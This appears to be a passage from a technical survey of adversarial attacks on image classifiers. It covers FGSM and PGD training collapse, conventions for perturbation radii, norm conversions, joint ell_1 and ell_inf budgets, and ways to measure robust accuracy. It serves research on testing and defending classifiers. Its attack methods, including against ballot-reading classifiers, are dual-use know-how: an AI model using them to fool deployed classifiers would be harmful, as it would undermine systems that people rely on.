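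*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, from the same year, studies the problem in deeper networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) relaxes the assumptions on ψ for two-layer networks. As the width and the input dimension grow, one step of a suitable size changes the sign with high probability, and the step's length relative to x tends to zero. The paper also gives an explicit rate, but only for activation functions with bounded slope.

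Bubeck and colleagues present their theorems as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity hypothesis. The theorems can hold even when a network has many linear pieces. In a random ReLU network with 3,072 inputs and 200,000 units, a random step of length 1 switches about 0.6% of the units and so crosses more than 1,000 borders between linear pieces, but each unit contributes so little that the gradient hardly changes. The real difference between the theorems and the line experiments is the 250% gradient error, which comes from trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent random numbers.

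### Measuring the departure from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest error of the approximation anywhere in the ball:

γ(ε, x) = the maximum of |J(θ, x + δ, y) − J(θ, x, y) − g·δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε.

In the two-pixel example, γ is 5ε², which is 0.8 at ε = 0.4. For any loss, γ never decreases as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one.

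The measure also bounds how much an attacker can change the loss, which is at most |g·δ| + γ(ε, x) for every δ in the ball. If both terms are small, no perturbation within the radius can raise the loss much. Qin and colleagues searched for the maximum that defines γ with 50 steps of PGD, so their values are lower bounds on γ.

They applied the measure to adversarial training, which computes new examples against the current model at each update. They trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using 1 to 16 PGD steps per example, and tested it with a strong attack that tries every wrong class as a target.

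| PGD steps in training | Approximate size of γ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

An error of 10 in the predicted loss makes the first-order approximation useless, since a model that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3. Adversarial training with one- or two-step attacks produced a loss surface so uneven that short attacks couldn't find adversarial examples that still existed. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation.

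Qin and colleagues then penalised γ during training. With two search steps per image and no training on adversarial examples, the network had a robust accuracy of 44.50%, while two-step adversarial training again gave 0%. The small number of steps alone therefore did not explain the failure. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, also penalising |g·δ| gave 47.0% with two steps, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps.

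### The collapse of one-step adversarial training

Adversarial training with N steps of PGD takes about N times as long as ordinary training, which is a strong incentive to use FGSM instead. Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training often goes well at first and then suddenly fails, which they named catastrophic overfitting. The model remains robust to FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images.

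Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before then, the average loss after PGD's many steps had never been more than 1.05 times the loss after FGSM's single step.

They also tracked gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Alignment was 0.85 before any training, which helps to explain why FGSM training works at the beginning. It later fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

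FGSM training uses only one perturbation per image at each update. The training loss falls if the model becomes robust throughout the ball, but it also falls if the loss surface bends so that the gradient at x points to a corner of the ball where the loss is low. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the model is robust.

Whether training collapses depends on the radius. With the training schedule used, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255. With a random starting point in the ball, it worked up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. The table gives robust accuracy under 50-step PGD for networks trained and tested at the same radius.

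| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a penalty on low gradient alignment | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The 9.92% for two-step PGD is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so only some of the runs collapsed. Accuracy on unaltered images doesn't reveal a collapse either. At 16/255, it was higher for the collapsed FGSM networks (73.76%) than for those trained with ten-step PGD (60.28%).

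Wong and colleagues introduced the random start in this form and suggested that it helps by giving the model more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner of the ball, which removed the variety in size. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. They propose instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, which reduces the error of the linear approximation. Their formula puts the root-mean-square ell_2 norm at

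√d × √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With the recommended step size, α = 1.25ε, a random start gives a perturbation of length about 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM. The error of the linear approximation grows roughly as the square of the length, so the random start reduces it by about a fifth. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 did almost as well, reaching 45.35% robust accuracy against 45.60% with the random start when training stopped before any collapse. The length formula also fits a failure that Wong and colleagues reported at ε = 8/255, where a random start gave 46.06% robust accuracy with α = 10/255 but 0.00% with α = 16/255. The larger step equals 2ε, so it pushes every coordinate to the edge of the ball and restores the full length ε√d.

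Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse at ε = 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, so a collapse doesn't require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise, so slight changes to the image switched many ReLU units. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

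The limiting radius varies across datasets. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, training with a random start had already collapsed at 8/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training kept 20.6% robust accuracy at 6/255, while the random-start version fell to 0.1%. This reverses the pattern on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet result comes from a single run of each method. Collapse also depends on the length of training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 but didn't prevent it.

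### Work on the collapse since 2025

Researchers still study one-step training because it saves so much computation. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by method, such as adding noise or adapting the step size during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* replaces the FGSM step with the best step for a finite p, starts from a noisy image and penalises differences between the model's outputs before and after the step. On CIFAR-10, this gave 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same recipe with an FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs, so the noise and the penalty weren't enough by themselves to prevent collapse.

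*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that overshooting occurs in real training. The attack step lowers the loss on some training examples, as in the two-pixel example at ε = 0.8. A few of these "abnormal" examples appear before the collapse, and penalizing them prevents it.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) finds no consistent warning of the collapse in training logs recorded once per epoch. In its example, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. This is compatible with the finding on abnormal examples, because detecting one requires comparing the loss before and after the attack step, which an ordinary log doesn't do. A short PGD attack does reveal the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran five steps on one batch of training images and stopped training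 when accuracy dropped. They obtained a plain FGSM model with 38.86% robust accuracy this way.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. The weight-drift account attributes it to the weights gradually moving in a direction that the training objective doesn't reflect. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that the model overfits to the FGSM perturbation as if it were a backdoor trigger, a hidden pattern that produces a particular response.

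## Units, conversions and conventional values of the radius

A radius is a distance between images, so its meaning depends on the units of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 255, an ell_∞ radius of 8/255 lets each colour value rise or fall by at most eight levels, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Qin and colleagues likewise explain 4/255 as a change of up to four levels in either direction.

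### The same radius on different scales

Some software maps pixel values to the range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. Many networks take standardised values, calculated by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The table shows a change of eight levels on each scale, and the effect of entering 8/255 without converting it. The last row assumes a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

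| Scale of the pixel values | Eight levels | Effect of entering 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 8 levels |
| 0 to 255 | 8 | 0.03 levels |
| −1 to 1 | 0.063 | 4 levels |
| standardised | 0.125 | 2 levels |

Using a radius meant for the 0-to-1 scale on images with pixel values from 0 to 255 makes a model look more robust than it is, because the attack hardly changes the image.

When the channels have different standard deviations, each needs its own radius. Standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.25 turn a radius of 8/255 into 0.157 and 0.125. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) rescales ε for normalised CIFAR-10 inputs to keep the change in the original 8-bit pixels the same. An ell_2 ball can't be converted with a single number, because unequal scaling stretches it into an ellipsoid. It is simpler to attack the image on the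 0-to-1 scale and treat the standardisation as the model's first layer.

Units can differ even within one paper. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 0.3 for MNIST, on the 0-to-1 scale, and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, on the 0-to-255 scale. The MNIST radius equals 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, so it is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 radius.

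The panda example has the same problem. Goodfellow and colleagues give its radius as 0.007 and say that this equals the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On the 0-to-1 scale, one level is 0.0039, so 0.007 would be 1.8 levels. For 0.007 to be one level, the input range would have to be about 1.8 units wide (0.007 × 255), or between 1.66 and 1.91 allowing for rounding. The nearest common range, −1 to 1, is 2 units wide, so one level is 0.0078, which becomes 0.007 only if it is truncated rather than rounded.

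### Clipping and rounding

Clipping x + δ to the valid range reduces how far pixel values near black or full intensity can move in one direction. At a radius of 8/255, a value of 0.98 can fall by 0.031 but rise by only 0.02. On MNIST, most pixels are black and can only get lighter.

Clipping never makes a perturbation larger, because the benign image is already within the valid range. An ell_2 or ell_1 perturbation that satisfies its bound before clipping still satisfies it afterwards, but clipping may reduce its norm below epsilon.

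Saving the result as an 8-bit image also rounds each value to a whole level. Carlini and Wagner ignore this rounding while searching for a perturbation, then round at the end. If rounding spoils the attack, they search nearby whole-level images by changing one value at a time. They count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. They say rounding rarely matters for FGSM at ε = 0.1. That radius is 25.5 levels, while rounding moves a value by at most half a level. Their own attack makes much smaller changes, so rounding can undo it.

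Saving an image rounds away any change of less than half a level, but it turns changes just above half a level into a full level, so it can also increase a perturbation's norm. If every value changes by 0.6 levels, rounding makes the perturbation two-thirds larger. In ell_∞ attacks, rounding can't push a perturbation past the bound when ε is a whole number of levels, which is one advantage of radii such as 8/255. A radius of 0.25 is 63.75 levels, so a change of that size rounds to 64 levels and exceeds the bound.

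### Converting between norms

If all d values of an image change by ε, the perturbation has an ell_∞ norm of ε, an ell_2 norm of ε√d and an ell_1 norm of εd. Such a perturbation lies at a corner of the ell_∞ ball, where FGSM normally ends. The table gives these norms for some common radii.

| Image | ell_∞ radius | ell_2 norm at the corner | ell_1 norm at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, d = 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235 |
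| CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| 224×224 colour, d = 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 2,361 |
| 224×224 colour, d = 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 | 4,722 |

Dividing by √d gives the reverse conversion. An ell_2 radius of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3 levels. Within the same radius, an ell_2 attacker could instead change 254 of the 3,072 values by eight levels each, or a single value by 127 levels.

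*Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) pairs an ell_infinity radius of 4/255 with an ell_2 radius of 0.87 for CIFAR-10, and 0.1 with 2.8 for MNIST. Both pairs match the corner rule. The ell_1 radii are 1.74 and 5.6, exactly twice the ell_2 radii. The corner rule would give 48 and 78, so the ell_1 attacks have a much smaller budget by this measure.

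The corner rule gives the smallest ell_2 ball that contains the whole ell_∞ ball, but this ell_2 ball also contains many perturbations that the ell_∞ bound forbids. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its radius is 1.74, which allows an attacker to change three colour values from 0 to 1. Other rules give very different radii for the same ell_∞ ball.

| What the ell_2 radius should match | ell_2 radius |
|---|---|
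| largest ell_2 ball inside the ell_∞ ball | 0.031 |
| same volume as the ell_∞ ball | 0.84 |
| typical length of a random perturbation in the ell_∞ ball | 1.00 |
| smallest ell_2 ball that contains the ell_∞ ball | 1.74 |

One way to convert an ell_∞ radius ε to an ell_2 radius is to match the volumes of the two balls. A user of the PyTorch forum asked for this conversion in *L_inf norm equivalent of L_2 norm. in higher dimensions*, and guessed that an ell_∞ radius of 0.1 on MNIST corresponds to an ell_2 radius of about 1.3. In d dimensions, the ell_∞ ball is a cube of volume (2ε)^d, and the ell_2 ball of equal volume has a radius of about 0.484ε√d when d is large, or 1.36 for MNIST with ε = 0.1.

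An ell_∞ ball and an ell_2 ball of equal volume can share almost none of that volume. In the CIFAR-10 example, random points in the ell_∞ ball have ell_2 norms of about 1.00, with a standard deviation of only 0.008. The ell_2 ball of equal volume has a radius of 0.84, so nearly all of the ell_∞ ball lies outside it. Since the volumes are equal, nearly all of the ell_2 ball also lies outside the ell_∞ ball. Changing the radius cannot solve this, because it changes the ball's size but not its shape.

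### Image size and the ell_2 radius

Copying each pixel of a perturbed image into a 2×2 block doubles the image's width and height. The picture and the perturbation look the same apart from their size. The perturbation's ell_∞ norm stays the same, its ell_2 norm doubles, and its ell_1 norm quadruples.

A fixed ell_2 radius therefore allows less change per value in a larger image. A perturbation of ell_2 norm 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by 2.3 levels at 32×32 pixels but by only 0.33 levels at 224×224, where rounding to whole levels would remove it. To keep the change per value constant, ε must grow in proportion to √d. Since √d is 7 times larger at 224×224 than at 32×32, a radius of 0.5 at the smaller size corresponds to 3.5 at the larger one.

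*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), which uses adversarially trained classifiers to generate images, roughly follows this rule. It uses radii of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 3.5 for a restricted version of ImageNet and 3 for ImageNet itself. The exact radius mattered little for generating images, since a CIFAR-10 model trained at 1.0 gave almost the same results, but a factor of two could matter much more in a robustness test.

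The √d rule keeps the average change per value constant, but not the difficulty of the attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, for networks with random weights, the first-order effect of such a perturbation still grows in proportion to √d. Models for the same dataset can also take different image sizes, which changes what a given ell_2 radius means per value. A radius of 3, spread evenly, is 1.97 levels per value at 224×224 pixels and 1.15 at 384×384.

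### Where the conventional values come from

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should ignore changes too small for the file to record. This precision argument gives a natural limit for ε of one level, or 1/255 of the range. The panda perturbation is one full level, so it is at the limit, not below it. The argument has little bearing on attacks on saved images, because a change that survives rounding is at least one level.

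The same paper used a radius of 0.25 on MNIST, about 64 times the precision limit, for a separate reason. MNIST pixels are nearly binary, each roughly recording ink or no ink. A change of up to 0.25 in either direction covers a range of width 0.5, and Goodfellow and colleagues expected a classifier to classify the altered digits correctly because people can still read them easily. This reasoning doesn't carry over to photographs, where intermediate values matter.

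Mądry and colleagues raised the MNIST radius to 0.3 and introduced a radius of eight levels in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, but gave no reason for these exact numbers. They did identify an upper limit of 0.5, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than that can turn any image into the same uniform grey. They used this argument against an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a result based only on FGSM.

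*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) offers some support for 0.3 after the fact. It repeated the MNIST training at radii from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and found that training didn't work above 0.3. Failure is unavoidable from 0.5 upwards, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Only the failure at 0.4 is evidence about the training method, and it doesn't show that 0.3 is the right radius for a security test.

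For a while, researchers used several radii for CIFAR-10. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used 4/255 for ell_∞ attacks and 0.314, or about 80/255, for ell_2 attacks. It also used 0.005, or about 1.3/255, on restricted ImageNet. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* tested one CIFAR-10 model at 2/255 and another at 8/255. In 2019, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* called an ell_2 radius of 0.5 a relatively standard benchmark for CIFAR-10.

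A public leaderboard, which already had more than 120 evaluations, then helped to standardize the values. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) chose 8/255 and an ell_2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For ImageNet, they chose 4/255. They took these thresholds from the literature and write that they had been chosen there so that the true label should stay the same. A shared radius makes results comparable, but citing earlier work doesn't justify the values, because that work lacked a reason for them.

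The radius for ImageNet was less settled. Qin and colleagues tested 4/255 and 16/255. They said 16/255 had become the norm but doubted that it was a sensible choice.

The table converts the main values to levels, assuming that ell_2 perturbations spread evenly and that ImageNet images have 224×224 pixels.

| Work | Dataset | Radius | Levels per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | ImageNet (panda) | 0.007 on the network's own scale | 1 |
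| Goodfellow and colleagues | MNIST | ell_∞, 0.25 | 63.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | ell_∞, 0.3 | 76.5 |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ell_∞, 8/255 | 8 |
| *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* | CIFAR-10 | ell_2, 0.314 | 1.4 |
| Croce and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ell_2, 0.5 | 2.3 |
| *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* | ImageNet | ell_2, 3 | 2.0 |
| Qin and colleagues | ImageNet | ell_∞, 4/255 and 16/255 | 4 and 16 |

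Every value after the panda example exceeds the precision limit, so these radii need another justification, such as that people can't see the change or that it leaves the true label intact. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, advise researchers to justify any ell_p bound they use, since the right distance and ε depend on the task.

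### Radii in use in 2026

The standard CIFAR-10 radius has hardly changed. *SORA* uses 8/255 for most of its datasets only because earlier work did. It lowers ε to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale medical images, so that the perturbation stays imperceptible and does not change the true label.

A new kind of image may have no conventional radius. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. They describe a radius of 8/255 as well established for CIFAR-10 but found no equivalent for their 40×50-pixel greyscale images. They printed adversarial examples at six strengths for each attack, and a panel of six election security experts voted on which strengths counted as imperceptible.

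The panel chose 16/255 for ell_∞ attacks, 2 for ell_2 and 20 for ell_1. These images have d = 2,000, so under the corner rule 16/255 corresponds to an ell_2 radius of 2.8 and an ell_1 radius of 125. The chosen ell_1 radius is less than a sixth of that. The panel judged each attack's appearance separately, and an ell_1 attack can concentrate its budget on a few pixels.

### Limits on total and local change

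Some researchers combine two norms to limit both the total change and the change to any one value. One attack by Kamal and colleagues changes at most 20 pixels, each by at most 64/255.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, combine a total budget B with a cap c on each value. The allowed perturbations are

{δ : ‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ c and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d}.

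The budget B is 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. With c = 1, the cap c has no effect, and the attacker can use a budget of 4 to switch four values from 0 to 1. With c = 8/255, using the full budget of 4 requires changing at least 128 values. Lowering c with B fixed can only remove perturbations from the set.

They tested three ell_1 attacks on ordinarily trained models, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, and capped the change to any single value. Across all 18, the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. For one CIFAR-10 network, a cap of 8/255 reduced the success rate of APGD, an adaptive version of PGD, from 96.91% to 93.02%. Large changes to single values are common in ell_1 attacks but were mostly unnecessary for success against these models. Results for adversarially trained models varied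 more.

In one ImageNet test, a cap of 4/255 raised the attack's success rate from 63.50% to 67.25%. Every adversarial example allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some.

The attacker also has to apply both limits during the search. Suppose a step produces the changes (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), the ell_1 budget is B = 0.6, the cap on each pixel's change is c = 0.3, and all three pixel values are far from black and white. Projecting onto the ell_1 ball alone subtracts 0.1 from each change and gives (0.4, 0.2, 0). Clipping to the cap afterwards gives (0.3, 0.2, 0), which uses only 0.5 of the budget. The exact projection onto both limits subtracts 0.05 from each change and then applies the cap, giving (0.3, 0.25, 0.05), which uses all 0.6.

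Shirian and colleagues find the amount to subtract by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. They apply this projection after every step in attacks with a fixed budget, so the attack can shift its budget to other values when some reach the cap. This preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping a finished perturbation.

*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) uses the same kind of joint limit but defines the total as an average, with a mean absolute change per value of at most 4/255. The cap on each value varies randomly across the image, with a mean of 12/255 and a standard deviation of 2/255, but is the same for a pixel's three colours. If every cap were 12/255, the budget would allow a third of the values to change by the full amount.

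Averaging keeps the budget per value the same at every image size. On CIFAR-10, a mean of 4/255 allows a total change of 48, about 12 times the budget of 4 in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. For ImageNet images of 224×224 pixels, it allows a total of 2,361, about 118 times the budget of 20.

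## How attack success changes with the radius

A conventional radius such as 8/255 gives one robust accuracy per model. Measuring accuracy at many radii gives a curve, which starts at ε = 0 with the model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly. For a classifier that gives image x the label C(x), and N test images x_i with correct labels y_i, the true, or worst-case, robust accuracy is

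R(ε) = (1/N) × the number of images x_i for which C(x′) = y_i at every x′ with ‖x′ − x_i‖_p ≤ ε.

An image counts only if the model labels the whole ball around it correctly.

### True curves never rise, but measured ones can

If ε₁ < ε₂, the ball of radius ε₁ around an image lies inside the ball of radius ε₂. A model that labels every point in the larger ball correctly therefore does the same in the smaller one. Every image that counts toward R(ε₂) also counts toward R(ε₁), so R(ε₂) ≤ R(ε₁). This holds for any model and any norm, even if the balls include only valid images.

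An attack checks far less than the whole ball. Dong and colleagues define accuracy under attack by testing only the image that the attack returns:

Acc(ε) = (1/N) × the number of images x_i for which C(A(x_i, θ, ε)) = y_i.

This measured accuracy can rise with the radius if the attack is weak. In the two-pixel example from the section on the first-order approximation, FGSM raised the loss by 0.4 at both ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.4, but left it unchanged at ε = 0.6. If the predicted label flips once the loss rises by 0.3, FGSM succeeds at the two smaller radii and fails at ε = 0.6. The adversarial example it found at ε = 0.2 is still inside the ball of radius 0.6, but FGSM steps past it.

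Carlini and colleagues treat any drop in attack success at a larger radius as a sign that the attack is flawed. An attacker can prevent such drops by keeping the best perturbation found at any smaller radius. Some drops are too small to matter. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) attacked an undefended bird-species classifier and measured accuracies of 0.00% at a radius of 2 levels and 0.01% at 4 levels. The test set has 5,794 images, so the difference is less than one image per run.

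### Checks at large radii

The true curve must also approach zero. At an ell_∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey image, to which the model gives only one label. That label is correct for 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so R(0.5) is at most 10%. At a radius of 1, R is 0 for any model that uses more than one label, because the ball contains every image.

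Carlini and colleagues advise extending the plot of accuracy against radius until the attack succeeds on every image. If measured accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples that must exist. High measured accuracy can be suspect well below the radius at which theory guarantees that an attack can succeed. On CIFAR-10, noise with an ell_∞ norm of 0.2, or 51 of 255 pixel levels, makes most images unrecognisable. On MNIST, the median ell_2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no accurate classifier can be robust within a distance of 9 for most digits.

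Other checks compare one attack with another at the same radius. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and doubling the number of steps shouldn't improve the result. Attacks that use gradients should do better than those that don't. If the gradient attacks do worse, gradient obfuscation is the likely reason.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test of whether an attack is strong enough. It builds a two-class problem from the defended classifier in which adversarial examples always exist, then runs the attack on it. An attack that fails to find them is too weak for that defence. Passing the test is less conclusive, because the attack may still miss adversarial examples of the original classifier.

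### One distance per image

Let r(x) be the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify x, with r(x) = 0 if the model already misclassifies x. R(ε) is the share of test images with r(x) greater than ε, so a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve from one distance per image.

The three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) shows how this works for three images under an ell_∞ bound:

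| Image | Score | Smallest radius that flips the label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | 1.9 | 0.57 |

In the last row, the third pixel reaches black after a change of 0.4, so the other two have to change more. Robust accuracy is 100% up to a radius of 0.26, 67% from 0.26 to 0.34, 33% from 0.34 to 0.57, and 0% beyond 0.57. It crosses 50% at the median distance, 0.34. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance for attacks without a radius, because the success rate of these attacks should always be 100%.

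For attacks with a fixed radius, Dong and colleagues find each image's distance by binary search. They run the attack at one radius, then try a smaller radius if it succeeds or a larger one if it fails. Eight tests narrow a range of 16 levels to one-sixteenth of a level. The search assumes that an attack that works at one radius also works at every larger one. This is false for FGSM in the two-pixel example, where the attack succeeds at 0.2 but fails at 0.6. A search between 0 and 1.2 would start at 0.6 and then test only larger radii, so it would miss the success at 0.2.

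### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on R(ε), because an attack can miss adversarial examples inside the ball. Stronger attacks bring the bound closer to R(ε).

AutoAttack, the usual test for image classifiers, combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adapts its step size and raises the cross-entropy loss
- the same method with a loss that stays the same if the model multiplies all its logits by a constant, since large logits can make cross-entropy gradients vanish
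- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that searches near the decision boundary
- SquareAttack's random search

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail. If two attacks each fool 40% of the images, accuracy is 60% under either one alone, but only 20% under both if they fool entirely different images. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack tends to be only about 1% higher than under AutoAttack.

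AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, particularly for defences that interfere with gradients. RobustBench, the leaderboard that standardised the common radii, generally accepts only models that have non-zero input gradients and classify images without randomness or an optimisation loop. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it also welcomes adaptive attacks, which researchers tailor to one defence, and tracks the best known robust accuracy for each model.

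A certificate gives a bound from the other side. It is a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an image, and that distance is the image's certified radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. The true value lies between the two:

certified accuracy at ε ≤ R(ε) ≤ accuracy under attack at ε.

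One way to get a certificate is to bound how fast the model's score can change. The image (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) has a score of 1.2. If the score provably changes by at most 5 per unit of ell_∞ distance, no perturbation smaller than 1.2/5 = 0.24 can flip the label. If the best attack succeeds only at radii of 0.40 or more, the smallest perturbation that flips the label has a size between 0.24 and 0.40. At ε = 0.3, the image therefore counts as robust in the attacked accuracy but not in the certified accuracy. For this linear model, the exact rate is 3.5 and the exact size is 0.34, but for deep networks the gap between the two bounds is hard to close.

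In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the best defences without proofs often had orders of magnitude better estimated robustness than certified ones. They also pointed out that a certificate covers only the images it was computed for.

### The same networks at five radii

Redgrave and Czajka ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks at radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, while most papers use only 8/255. They trained each network five times, and the table gives the averages over those runs. The adversarially trained networks all used a training radius of 8/255.

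| Network and training | Clean | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary | 91.67% | 39.15% | 6.46% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| ResNet18, PGD | 74.39% | 68.33% | 62.14% | 49.59% | 28.40% |
| WideResNet, ordinary | 93.55% | 37.51% | 5.62% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 83.85% | 80.07% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| WideResNet, SIP-AT | 86.07% | 81.26% | 75.73% | 63.04% | 36.50% |

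The ordinary ResNet18 loses more than half of its accuracy when an attack can change each colour value by one level. At 4 levels, its accuracy is almost zero. At 8 levels, the standard radius, both ordinary networks have zero accuracy, so they can't be told apart by testing at that radius.

Redgrave and Czajka propose SIP-AT, a training method in which the attacks leave the most important pixel values unchanged. They choose these values by computing the gradient of an already trained network and taking the smallest set that accounts for at least half of the gradient's total magnitude. During testing, the attacker can change every pixel value.

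The ranking of the two adversarially trained WideResNets reverses as the radius grows. SIP-AT leads by 1.19 percentage points at 1 level, but PGD training leads by 0.23 at 2 levels, 3.27 at 4 levels and 9.02 at 8 levels. The gap at 2 levels is smaller than the reported spread across runs, so the curves could cross slightly before or after that point, but the gap at 4 levels is well above the spread. Testing only at 8/255 would hide SIP-AT's advantage on clean images and under the smallest attacks.

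The curves also cross on the bird images. A ResNet50 trained with SIP-AT has a clean accuracy of 57.21%, compared with 53.19% for friendly adversarial training, a method that uses the mildest perturbations that still cause errors. The two are nearly tied at 1 level, at 43.97% and 43.95%. Friendly adversarial training then leads by 35.26% to 31.68% at 2 levels and by 5.60% to 1.64% at 8. The curves don't cross for the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 networks with adversarial training, where SIP-AT has the highest accuracy at all five points.

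Redgrave and Czajka describe SIP-AT's robustness at larger radii as comparable to or better than that of other methods. This fits their ResNet18 results but not their WideResNet results, where SIP-AT is 9 points behind. Their PGD-trained ResNet18 is also a weak baseline, with 28.40% robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained about 50% with ten-step PGD training at the same radius. The difference between PGD and AutoAttack as tests is too small to explain the gap.

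The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Dong and colleagues' attack success rate leaves out images that the model already gets wrong. If an attack never corrects such an image, then

success rate at ε = 1 − Acc(ε)/Acc(0).

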